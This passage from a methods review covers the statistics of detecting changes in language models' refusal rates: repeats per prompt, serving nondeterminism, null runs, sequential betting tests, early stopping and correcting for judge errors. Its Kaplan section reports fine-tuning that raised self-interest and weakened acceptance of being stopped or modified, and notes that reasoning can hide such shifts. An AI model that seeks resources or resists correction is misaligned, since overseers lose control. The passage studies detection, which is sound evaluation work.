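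Even these figures are too favourable, because each small sample is part of the ground truth it is compared with. Agreement at 20 responses is 100% by construction. If a model refused every prompt with a probability of exactly one half, there would be no true majority to find, yet the majority among ten of the 20 responses would still match the majority among all 20 about 73% of the time.

The most common label among 20 repeats can also be wrong. If the true refusal probability is 60%, 20 repeats give the correct label, "refusal", about 81% of the time, with ties split evenly. This falls to 73% with ten repeats and 65% with three. For a prompt with a refusal probability of 90%, three repeats give the correct label 97% of the time. The right number of repeats therefore depends on how many borderline prompts the list contains. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B on these 876 prompts may not apply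 to another model or list.

The recommendations for a fixed temperature have the same problem in a more extreme form, because the ground truth is the majority of only five responses. At temperature 1.0, one response agreed with that majority 90.3% of the time, and three agreed with it 94.8% of the time. Larsen concludes that agreement above 97% requires all five. But the majority of all five is the ground truth itself, so the experiment cannot show how many repeats that level of reliability takes.

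Getting a prompt's majority label right is also much easier than estimating its refusal rate precisely. A prompt that a model refuses 55% of the time has the same true majority label as one it refuses 99% of the time, so an update that moved a prompt from one rate to the other would not change that label. With three repeats at a refusal probability of 90%, the standard error of the estimated refusal rate is 17 percentage points. Three repeats per version can never show a significant change in a single prompt, because even a switch from three refusals to none has a p-value of 10%.

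For an average over many prompts, however, three repeats may be enough. In the 200-prompt example, they would give only 35% power to detect the two-point fall, but about 640 similar prompts would raise the power to 80%. The evaluator should average the raw verdicts here, because converting each prompt to its majority label first would discard most of the information about partial shifts.

### A hundred repeats of 90 prompts

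*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used far more repeats and far fewer prompts. Its method borrows from reliability engineering, where testers run a component under stress until it has failed often enough to estimate its failure rate. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) each received 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. Each model responded to every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

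Broadwater reports that estimates of the failure probability settled after roughly 20 to 50 repeats per prompt, with diminishing returns beyond that. In statistical theory there is no such threshold, and the standard error keeps shrinking, more and more slowly, as repeats are added. For a refusal probability of 90%, it is 6.7 percentage points with 20 repeats, 4.2 with 50 and 3.0 with 100. Whether 4.2 points is precise enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The published plot of estimates against repeats also averages over prompts, and an average settles sooner than the estimates for individual prompts.

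Broadwater suggests adding repeats until the estimates stabilise. This is risky for prompts that a model nearly always refuses. If the refusal probability is 95%, the first 13 responses will all be refusals about half the time. In those cases the estimate will stay at 100% and look stable even though it is wrong. A confidence sequence would be a safer basis for deciding when to stop.

The results also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. The judge classified responses as safe, harmful, non-refusing (for example, hedging or changing the subject without declining) or gibberish. At temperature 0, three definitions of failure gave these rates for two of the models:

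| Failures include | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful and non-refusing responses | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, non-refusing and gibberish responses | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under every definition, but the size of the gap varies more than fourfold. Each figure already rests on 9,000 responses per model, so more repeats would do little to settle how much worse it is. The choice of definition also affects the apparent effect of temperature. Under the broadest definition, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Harmful and non-refusing responses made up only 1.7 of the 8 points at temperature 0, so at least three points of the five-point drop must have come from fewer gibberish responses.

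Broadwater's main claim is that testing each prompt only a few times hides failures. One piece of evidence is that fewer prompts were free of failures after many repeats than after three. This is bound to happen whenever failures are rare but possible, and it is a good reason to repeat prompts when looking for failures.

The other piece of evidence is weaker. With three repeats at temperature 0, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, so they looked about equally safe. But with 100 repeats of the same prompts at the same temperature, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%. More repeats make an average more precise but don't change its expected value. On the scale used for the three repeats, which gives half a point for non-refusing responses, Gemma's 100 repeats would average about 0.88. If the responses are independent, a gap of about 0.1 is too large to be chance, so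 something else probably differed between the two stages, such as the judging or the serving conditions.

The calculation assumes that repeated responses are independent, and Broadwater acknowledges that they may not be. They can share server conditions, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. The concern is greatest at temperature 0, where the study used the most repeats. A hundred responses from the same server under the same load may be little more than copies of one response.

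### Why temperature 0 does not remove variation

At temperature 0, Larsen's five responses to a prompt were identical character for character for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The differences probably come from the batch-dependent rounding described earlier. To demonstrate its effect, Thinking Machines sent a much larger Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the routines that add up numbers with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

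*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this kind of variation affects refusals. Changing how the server grouped requests changed 0.51% of the safety labels for three very small models. But one reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that 17 were real. The rest came from the automatic scoring, which sometimes misread a reworded refusal, for example. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspect cases, 22 changed label again with the standard software, and none changed with routines that give the same result for any batch size.

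Across 15 models, Kadadekar found that changes in batching altered between 0% and 2.39% of each model's safety labels, using automatic scoring without the manual correction. Models whose text changed more often also had more labels change (correlation 0.91), so an evaluator can get an early warning without a judge by checking whether repeated responses are identical. More labels changed from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81). This barely shifts the average across more than 100,000 records, but it shows that a change of serving software can push refusals in one direction.

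*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* gives higher figures for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It reports repeats of whole runs at temperature 0, with 100 prompts in each condition. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical between runs, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed, probably because a refusal usually shows in the first few words and much of the text diverges only after that. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled, so the refusal rate on harmful prompts moved by at most two points in nine repeated conditions. Chance would produce about the same movement, since changes in 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts on 100 prompts imply a standard error of one to two points. Two versions of a model tested at temperature 0 can therefore differ in refusal rate by a point or two even if they are identical.

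These figures are lower than Larsen's, in which 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, but much of the difference comes from how changes were counted. Larsen counted a prompt as changed if any of its five responses disagreed, which can give up to two and a half times as many changed prompts as comparing two responses. At that maximum, 1.0% to 4.3% would become roughly 2.5% to 11%. Larsen also used three labels instead of two.

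Some of the variation comes from the judge. Larsen checked this by looking only at prompts for which all five responses were identical, so that any difference in labels must come from the judge. The judge labelled identical responses inconsistently for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5. So at least 9 of the 81 prompts that flipped for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 flipped because of the judge. The true number may be much higher, since the judge alone would produce about 51 flips if it were equally inconsistent on the other prompts.

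Larsen's judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made it less consistent, but a temperature of 0 would not have made it fully consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges and found that they reversed 2.8% and 7.9% of their verdicts at temperature 0, down from about 13% and 14% at 1.0. Evaluators can separate variation in the judge's verdicts from variation in the model's responses by repeating the judgement as well as the response.

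Evaluators who run a model on their own hardware can remove the variation caused by batching, but the model then runs more slowly. In a trial by Thinking Machines, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version of the fixed routines. People who test a model through a company's servers usually can't remove this variation. They can instead spread the repeats over different times of day and alternate between the old and new versions of the model, so that changes in server load affect both about equally.

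### Three, ten or fifty

The published recommendations of 3, 10 and 20 to 50 repeats answer different questions. Adding the calculations from earlier sections gives a wider range:

| Question | Repeats per prompt |
|---|---|
| What is the model's most common label for this prompt? | 3 for about 95% agreement with the majority of 20, 10 for about 98% (Larsen, one model) |
| How likely is the model to refuse this prompt? | 20 to 50 (Broadwater), for a standard error of about 4 to 7 points at a refusal probability of 90% |
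| Has this prompt's refusal probability fallen from 90% to 70%? | About 70 for each version |
| Has the average over the 200 example prompts fallen by two points? | 14 for each version |
| Is the chance of compliance with this prompt below 1%? | 299, with no compliance |

The fourth row is the usual one for an update, and the only one where more prompts can take the place of repeats.

Cost is often a weak reason for using too few repeats. At the token prices Broadwater used, running 225 prompts 50 times each costs about $0.95 per model, including the judge, compared with $0.06 for three times each. Models that reason at length before responding would cost more, but an evaluator could still afford to repeat a short list of important prompts many times.

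### Frontier models

Few published studies repeat refusal prompts on the most capable models available. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides some of the most recent data, collected in August 2026. Six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each responded once to 7,664 prompts. Jordan then ran the refused prompts four more times, excluding the most harmful ones, and collected 18,072 more responses. In this retest, between 9 and 144 prompts per model drew at least one refusal and at least one other response.

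In all, 399 such combinations of prompt and model went on to the next stage, about 9% of the 4,518 retested. This shows that frontier models also waver, but it doesn't measure how many prompts they waver on. Four repeats would miss two thirds of the prompts with a refusal probability of 90%. The retest also left out all prompts that a model happened to answer the first time, even those it would often refuse.

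In a second experiment, Jordan sent 60 requests for negative opinions about institutions to nine models, ten times each. When asked directly, Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time and GPT-5.6 sol 58.8%. These averages don't show whether a model responds consistently when the same request is repeated.

Jordan also placed the same requests later in a conversation and found that the precision of the comparison depended mainly on the number of requests, not the number of repeats. The change of context affected the requests very differently, so the variance between prompts, D, was large. D would be much smaller for an update that slightly shifts a few prompts, and repeats would be more useful.

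Other studies of commercial models add little to this. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs on one occasion and 3 of 20 on another, under settings that were supposed to be deterministic. This difference is no evidence of a change, since an unchanged model would produce a gap at least this large about 45% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 refused the same request in all 15 runs through its website, but the Wilson interval for its refusal rate extends down to 80%. *RefusalBench* made five attempts per prompt on frontier models, but its refusal rates pool attempts across many prompts, so most of them don't show whether the five attempts at a prompt had the same outcome.

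None of these results gives the within-prompt variance of a frontier model's refusals, which an evaluator most needs to know when choosing between more prompts and more repeats. For now, the evaluator has to estimate it in a pilot by sending a random sample of the intended prompts to the unchanged model several times each.

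## Experiments with known changes and early stopping

Repeating prompts on an unchanged model measures the noise in a refusal test. To check whether the test can detect a real change, researchers can change a model on purpose and count how often the test detects the difference. Few have done this with refusals. Most of the experiments below measured toxicity, accuracy or other behaviour, and early stopping reduced sample sizes most when researchers scored one model at a time rather than comparing two versions.

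### Null runs

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used a null run to check tests of model behaviour. A null run compares an unchanged model with itself, so any difference is noise. Kaplan tested two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 40 configurations with different training and settings, and sent every question to each configuration twice.

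The experiments used three sets of questions. The self-interest set tested whether the model would decline to expand its own resources, and the oversight set tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these had 30 questions, with six wordings per question. The third set measured refusals, using 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, with one wording per request.

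With a 5% false alarm rate, about 2 of the 40 null runs should show a significant difference on each set. Kaplan found 2 on self-interest, 1 on oversight and none on refusals. These results rule out a badly inflated false alarm rate, but 40 runs are too few to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 10%. The 95% Wilson interval for 2 out of 40 is 1.4% to 16.5%.

Richter and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their betting test. They compared each of three models with itself 24 times, using up to 4,000 prompts each time, and the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also checked ten fine-tuned versions of one model, with 24 runs each. One version set off false alarms in two runs (8%), and the other nine set off none. The overall rate of two in 240 runs is well below 5%, which is normal for an e-process because Ville's inequality only sets an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

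They also tried peeking at the results by running the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an ordinary test that compares two distributions, after every 25 prompts. It raised 4 false alarms in 72 runs, against 1 for the betting test, a difference that could easily be chance. Getting so few false alarms from 160 looks is more surprising. One likely reason is that the ordinary test assumes two independent samples, but both sets of responses came from the same prompts, so they resembled each other more than independent samples would.

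A null run also helps with planning. If an evaluator sends each prompt once in each of two runs, the share of verdicts that change estimates twice the within-prompt variance W. When the expected change is small, the evaluator can use this share as d in the earlier formula for the minimum detectable change, 2.8 × √(d/n).

However, a null run can only reveal noise that differs between its two halves, and Kaplan drew both samples for each configuration under the same conditions. When Kaplan measured the unmodified Qwen model on different server instances (separately rented machines, not all with the same graphics card), its self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points, roughly the smallest change the test could reliably detect. In one comparison, a 2.8-point gap shrank to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded responses that took no position, so much of the gap may have come from the labelling of those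 responses.

An evaluator who tests the old version in March and the new one in June should therefore test the old version again in June. The difference between the old version's two results includes the effects of changes in the servers and the judge. The evaluator can only do this while the developer keeps the old version available.

### Refusals after training on harmful advice

Kaplan created changes of known strength by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further, on a small set of 6,000 medical questions with answers. Kaplan replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones and calls this share the dose. Every dose used the same questions and the same amount of training, so a difference between the 0% and 100% doses comes from the harmful answers, not from fine-tuning itself. The training data covered only medical advice, so any change in how the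 models handled HarmBench requests was a side effect.

With its reasoning switched on, the unmodified Qwen model refused 87.1% of the harmful requests. It refused 78.6% after the 0% dose and 62.3% after the 100% dose. Kaplan's test detected the 16-point drop between the two doses, but the 9-point drop from the unmodified model to the 0% dose could have been noise.

A larger test might well have detected the smaller fall too. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuning on correct advice lowered Qwen's refusals by 31 points and Llama's by 19. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but notes that earlier research also found harmless training data can weaken refusals. Fewer refusals did not clearly mean more harm, though. A second scorer, which rated responses from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned), rated Llama's responses to the harmful requests 0.46 points higher on average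 after this fine-tuning.

The minimum detectable change was between 11 and 23 points for refusals, depending on the comparison, and about 3 points for self-interest with Qwen's reasoning on. Two differences between the question sets explain most of this gap. The self-interest set produced 360 responses per configuration (30 questions, six wordings, two repeats), while the refusal set produced only 70. Qwen also gave the aligned answer to about 97% of the self-interest questions after the 0% dose but refused about 79% of the harmful requests, and responses vary less when the rate is near 100%. Each difference makes the variance of the refusal rate about five times larger. Together they increase the variance about 25 times and the standard error about five times.

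Rewordings are easy to write, but they don't always add as much information as new questions. Kaplan calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, so the six wordings of each question were not treated as independent. When Qwen reasoned before answering, the responses to different wordings were nearly independent anyway. With reasoning off, the design effect reached 3.0, so the 12 responses to each question gave only about as much information as four independent ones.

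The minimum detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. In one comparison with reasoning on, it was 14.7 points with 35 harmful requests. An evaluator who kept two responses per request would need about 300 requests to detect a five-point change in refusals and about 1,900 to detect a two-point change. The set of 35 was even less suited to showing that refusals had stayed the same. If the observed change had been exactly zero, the equivalence bound would still have been between 6.5 and 14 points.

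Kaplan also measured where the noise came from, though only for self-interest. The models' randomness accounted for 73% to 96% of the variance and the scorer for 2% to 16%. The rest came from real differences between questions in how much the model had changed. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better scorer would. More repeats of each question would also have helped, since they average out the models' randomness. In the comparison that found almost no change, these differences between questions contributed nothing to the variance, so repeating the same questions would have helped as much as adding new ones.

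In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven kinds of behaviour into one score, and the 100% dose lowered it by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. The self-interest score alone fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions for the main experiment, and the score fell by 12 points. A smaller fall was likely, because Kaplan had picked self-interest for its large fall in the preliminary run. If one topic stands out in a refusal test, the evaluator should likewise confirm the change on new prompts.

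### Changes that reasoning can hide

Users can choose whether Qwen3.5-9B writes out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, the 75% dose lowered the self-interest score by 1.2 points compared with the 0% dose, which was not significant and had an equivalence bound of 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the score fell by 30.4 points, so the training had clearly changed the model, even though the effect was barely visible in its answers after reasoning.

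The responses to harmful requests followed the same pattern on the seven-point scale. With reasoning on, the 75% dose had no effect on the average rating, and the 100% dose lowered it by 0.18. With reasoning off, the two doses lowered it by 1.43 and 3.09.

A few sentences of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. In a separate experiment with the 75% dose, self-interest fell by 21 points without reasoning and by 5 points after 256 tokens of it, even though most of the reasoning was unfinished when Kaplan cut it off. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the behaviour the model learned in its original safety training. Reasoning also raised every version's score, which left less room for differences near the top of the scale, but this effect is too small to account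 for 30 points.

How Kaplan handled unfinished responses also affected the result. In the main experiment, the 0% and 100% doses made Qwen run out of tokens at least once on 30% and 40% of the questions, respectively, and Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and kept the answer, the 75% dose lowered self-interest by 4.4 points, enough to detect. The training may have affected the longest attempts most, so discarding them probably hid part of the change.

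A comparison of refusal rates should therefore use the same reasoning setting, the same token limit and the same rule for unfinished responses for both versions. If users can switch reasoning off, the evaluator needs a second comparison with it off. Kaplan studied only two small models, and changes may be easier or harder to detect in larger ones.

### A betting test on changed models

Richter and colleagues also tested whether their method detects known changes. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 unsafe responses and saved ten snapshots of each during training. They then compared each snapshot with the original on prompts that can lead to toxic responses, using separate software to score the toxicity of every response from 0 to 1. For the Llama 3 snapshots closest to the original, the test detected a change within 2,000 prompts in almost 80% of 48 runs.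 Larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. Random noise in the toxicity scores slowed detection but did not lower the final detection rate.

The small neural network that chooses each bet assigns every possible toxicity score s a value φ(s) between −½ and ½. For each prompt, the bettor's wealth changes by the factor

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

The tolerance ε is the largest difference the evaluator is willing to ignore. The difference is measured as the largest average gap between φ(old score) and φ(new score) that any such network could produce. If the true gap is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so wealth cannot grow on average.

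To choose a tolerance, Richter and colleagues measured how much Llama 3's behavior changed when they altered only its sampling settings, such as temperature, and got 0.0038. They then fine-tuned the model on five groups of ordinary tasks, including translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic, and at low tolerances the test detected each change in every run. A developer could set a tolerance for refusals the same way, by measuring a difference everyone already accepts.

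A refusal version of this test would be simpler because the only scores are 0 and 1, so the network only has to set φ(1) − φ(0), which is the stake λ from the earlier betting example. The evaluator would need a judge that applies the same rule to both versions, separate lists of harmful and harmless prompts, and probably thousands of different prompts in random order. The figure of 2,000 does not apply to refusals, because most refusal verdicts match and give the bettor nothing to learn from, while two toxicity scores nearly always differ a little.

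The tolerance would also need a different formula. With yes-or-no scores, an ε of 0.01 corresponds to a tolerated change of about one percentage point, and dividing by e^0.01 reduces the bettor's wealth by about 1% on every prompt. In the 200-prompt example, where refusals fall by two points, the best stake increases wealth by only about 0.22% per prompt, so wealth would shrink even though the change is twice the tolerance. It would grow only if refusals fell by more than about four points. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any change beyond the tolerance, but the proof assumes that the network finds bets whose gains exceed the loss from this division, and no such bets exist for small changes in refusals.

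The evaluator can avoid the problem by subtracting the tolerated fall, m, inside the bet. If d is the old version's verdict minus the new one's, the evaluator multiplies wealth by 1 + λ(d − m), where λ is the stake. This factor averages at most 1 if the true fall is m or less, and wealth grows if the fall is larger and the stake is small enough. Detecting the two-point fall with a one-point tolerance would then take about 5,400 prompts on average, compared with about 1,350 with no tolerance.

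### How much early stopping saved

Arviv and colleagues applied group sequential testing to the Open VLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that process images and text. They used records for 206 models on six datasets with about 14,400 questions, and stopped testing each model once its score was precise enough. Reaching a 95% interval of ±2.5 points took about 20% of the questions, ±2 points took about 30%, and ±1.5 points took about half.

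These savings depend partly on how the leaderboard calculates its scores. Each dataset counts for one sixth of the total, but MMBench contains about half the questions, so most of the later questions add little precision. With all 14,400 questions, the interval is about ±1.35 points. If a test with equally weighted questions also ended at ±1.35 points, stopping at ±2.5 would save about 70% of the questions, and stopping at ±1.5 only about 20%. The same calculation applies to a refusal test that weights its prompts equally.

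Early stopping saved fewer questions when the two models being compared had similar scores. In 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed no more than 40% of the questions. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them, and about 24% of all pairs never reached significance. The test used a pooled variance instead of comparing the two models question by question, so a paired test might have found a difference in some of the pairs that never reached significance.

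*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Optstop ends a test when a 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, by default 5 points from end to end. The rule can apply to a single question or to a whole group of questions. A second rule can end the test if the interval stops narrowing before it reaches that width.

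Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, covering three types of score and low, middle and high performance, with about 200 questions and ten repeats in each. Pilditch ran every test to the end and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so the shorter and full results came from the same responses. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the responses overall, and 59% to 84% for yes-or-no scores, the type that applies to refusals. Optstop would have stopped after 318 of 2,000 responses for a model that solved about 5% of its questions, and after 815 of 1,980 for one that solved about half.

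On average, stopping early moved the yes-or-no scores by only 0.6 points. But in two of the three yes-or-no settings, the data were not enough to rule out an effect of more than 2 points. Across all nine settings, the average effect was close to zero. This suggests that stopping early causes little bias, but it is a poor guide to the random error in any one test.

In a simulation of the model that optstop uses for yes-or-no scores, intervals with a stated coverage of 94% contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. This is probably because optstop averages over the questions it has tested, while the simulation compared the result with the rate for a wider population of questions. With the simulation's settings, the choice of questions contributed as much variance as the random responses did. Leaving out half the variance makes an interval too narrow by a factor of √2, which would reduce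 94% coverage to about 82%. An evaluator making a claim about the wider population would therefore stop too early.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that when Wald's test was used on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, it stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, a reduction of 78%. The agents passed every trial, and with the settings used, Wald's test needs about 22 passes in a row to conclude that nothing is wrong. The reduction would therefore be smaller for an agent that sometimes failed.

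The pass rate never fell, so the fixed test and Wald's test had no fall to detect, and Bhardwaj lists their power as zero. A different method, which compares features such as the length and structure of the agents' responses, detected changes 86% of the time. Bhardwaj also calls this figure power, but the experiment contained no planted change, so some or all of these detections could be false alarms. Experiments with planted faults were still in preparation.

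### Rare compliance near the ceiling

When a model almost never succeeds, the interval near zero narrows quickly, and the test could stop before the first success. As a safeguard, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target whenever the estimated success rate is below 1%, so the interval must be narrower than one point for the test to stop. None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, so Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%, switching it on below 10% instead of 1%. The test stopped after 120 responses and estimated the rate at 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 responses and estimated 0.8% with it.

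The safeguard does not work for scores near 100%. Pilditch designed it for tests of ability, where a rare success matters more than a rare failure. In a test of harmful prompts, the rare event to worry about is compliance. If the evaluator scores each refusal as 1, a model that complies 0.65% of the time scores 99.35%, and optstop does not apply the safeguard. Its calculations otherwise treat 0 and 1 symmetrically, so the test would probably stop after about 120 responses, as it did in the simulation without the safeguard. If the responses were independent, there would be a 46% chance that none of them was compliant.

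Scoring the rare fault as 1 fixes this, with compliance as the fault for harmful prompts and refusal for harmless ones. Even then, the safeguard applies only below 1%, so a model that complies 2% of the time gets no extra testing. A test that stops based on the group average can also miss individual prompts that the model sometimes answers, and the safeguard doesn't help find them. The test that stopped after 318 responses had collected fewer than two per question.

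Comparing the rates of rare events also takes many responses. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misaligned-answer rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent responses from each version. The same calculation applies to compliance with harmful requests.

### Savings when the change is small

A saving of 80% means the full test collected about five times as many responses as its precision target required. The tests above had loose targets. If an evaluator uses optstop's default width on each of two versions separately, with the same fixed list of prompts, the standard error of each refusal rate is about 1.15 points and the minimum detectable change between them is about 4.6 points. Halving the width would take about four times as many responses. The yes-or-no test that stopped after 318 responses would then need about 1,270, and the one that stopped after 815 would need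 about 3,260, more than the full test contained.

A test designed to find a change can save a lot only if the change is larger than planned. In the 200-prompt example, a fixed design needs about 1,775 prompts, sent once to each version, for 80% power to detect a two-point fall. With five looks and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, the maximum rises to about 1,825, and the average depends on what the update actually did:

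| True fall in refusals | Average prompts used | Compared with the fixed design |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | about 860 | 51% fewer |
| 2 points | about 1,450 | 18% fewer |
| None | just under 1,825 | 2% to 3% more |

If most updates barely affect refusals, most tests will run to the end and use slightly more samples than a fixed design. A futility rule could stop some of them earlier, but it would reduce power. It also would not show that refusals had stayed the same, because a shortened test gives a wider equivalence bound.

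## Errors made by the judge that labels refusals

The calculations so far assume that the judge's labels are correct, but the judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. It may label the same response differently on a second reading, as Larsen's did, but random errors like this average out over many responses. Systematic errors remain however many responses are collected. If a judge mistakes 3% of ordinary answers for refusals, a model that never refuses will have a measured refusal rate of about 3%. With 100,000 responses, the 95% interval would narrow to between 2.9% and 3.1%, but the estimate would be no closer to the true rate of zero.

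### From the true rate to the measured rate

Sensitivity and specificity measure a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals. Specificity is the share of all other responses that it does not label as refusals. A response is a real refusal if careful human raters would call it one under the written rule.

If the true refusal rate is p, real refusals labelled as refusals make up p × sensitivity of all responses. The other responses are a share 1 − p of the total, and the judge mislabels a fraction 1 − specificity of them. Adding the two gives

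measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, this simplifies to 0.03 + 0.92p.

| True refusal rate | Measured refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 85.8% |
| 100% | 95.0% |

The judge's errors multiply any true change by 0.92 (sensitivity + specificity − 1), so a ten-point fall looks like a fall of 9.2 points. The mislabelled responses also add noise. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,680 independent responses per version with this judge, compared with 1,060 with a perfect one. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 7,760, compared with 2,320, because at a true rate of 1% three quarters of the responses labelled as refusals are mislabelled.

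Real judges of refusals can be about this accurate. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, the judge agreed with the final human label on 95 of 100 responses. But only 23 of the 100 responses were compliant. Even if the judge labeled all 23 correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its specificity would extend down to 86%, far too imprecise to measure a low over-refusal rate.

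### Correcting the rate

Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A measured rate of 12.2% becomes (0.122 − 0.03)/0.92, or 10%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails if the denominator is zero, which happens when the judge is equally likely to label ordinary answers and real refusals as refusals. The formula can also give impossible results, such as −1.1% for a measured rate of 2%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that negative estimates are common and that the usual calculation wrongly treats the test's accuracy as known exactly.

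An evaluator has to estimate that accuracy by comparing the judge with human labels, and a small sample of labels can limit the precision of the whole study. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + p² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here r is the measured refusal rate over n responses, a is the judge's sensitivity estimated from m₁ responses that humans labelled as refusals, and b is its specificity estimated from m₀ responses that humans labelled as non-refusals.

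Suppose a judge labels 244 of 2,000 independent responses as refusals, and human raters find that it was right on 95 of 100 real refusals and 97 of 100 other responses. Correcting for the judge's errors gives a refusal rate of 10%. If the judge's accuracy were known exactly, the standard error would be 0.8 percentage points. Including the uncertainty in its accuracy raises this to 1.9 points, and judging an unlimited number of responses would lower it only to 1.7. The 95% interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend, which includes an adjustment for small samples, runs from 4.9% to 13.2%. Ignoring the uncertainty in the judge's accuracy would give an interval of 8.4% to 11.6%.

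Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, because 90% of the responses are not refusals. Labelling 175 non-refusals and 25 refusals, instead of 100 of each, would lower the standard error to 1.6 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a good split from a small pilot. A simple random sample of 200 responses would do nearly as well here, since it would contain about 180 non-refusals and 20 refusals.

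Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They choose the values that make all the labels most probable, but keep the judge's error rates within 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled sample. These bounds stop a few unusual labels from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, not refusals, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all responses alike. Setting separate bounds for responses on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. These reductions in squared error mean that the typical error fell by up to about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

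If the bounds exclude the judge's real error rates, the estimate stays biased no matter how much data the evaluator collects. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, a wrong assumption about false positives harms the estimate most. The same is true of the Rogan–Gladen formula. With a measured rate of 12.2%, assuming a specificity of 98% instead of 97% raises the corrected rate from 10% to 11%, while assuming a sensitivity of 96% instead of 95% lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points.

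### When judge errors cancel

An evaluator who only wants to know whether refusals changed may not need to correct for the judge's errors. Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still detect a change, because errors that are the same before and after an update cancel in the comparison. In the example above, when the true rate is zero, the 3% of false refusals appears in both measured rates and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If nothing has changed, the measured difference averages zero.

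But the shrinkage does not cancel, and it can be severe. In a separate test of medical advice, Kaplan's classifier recognised every correct answer as safe but labelled only 77% of known harmful answers as harmful. It flagged 54% of the answers from one fine-tuned model, so if it missed harmful answers from that model at the same rate, the true figure was about 70%. Correcting a change for shrinkage doesn't make it more statistically significant, because the correction enlarges the change and its standard error by the same factor.

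The argument also requires equal error rates for the two versions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the exact condition for two sets of responses. Let the bias of each measured rate be the share of responses falsely labelled as refusals minus the share that are missed refusals:

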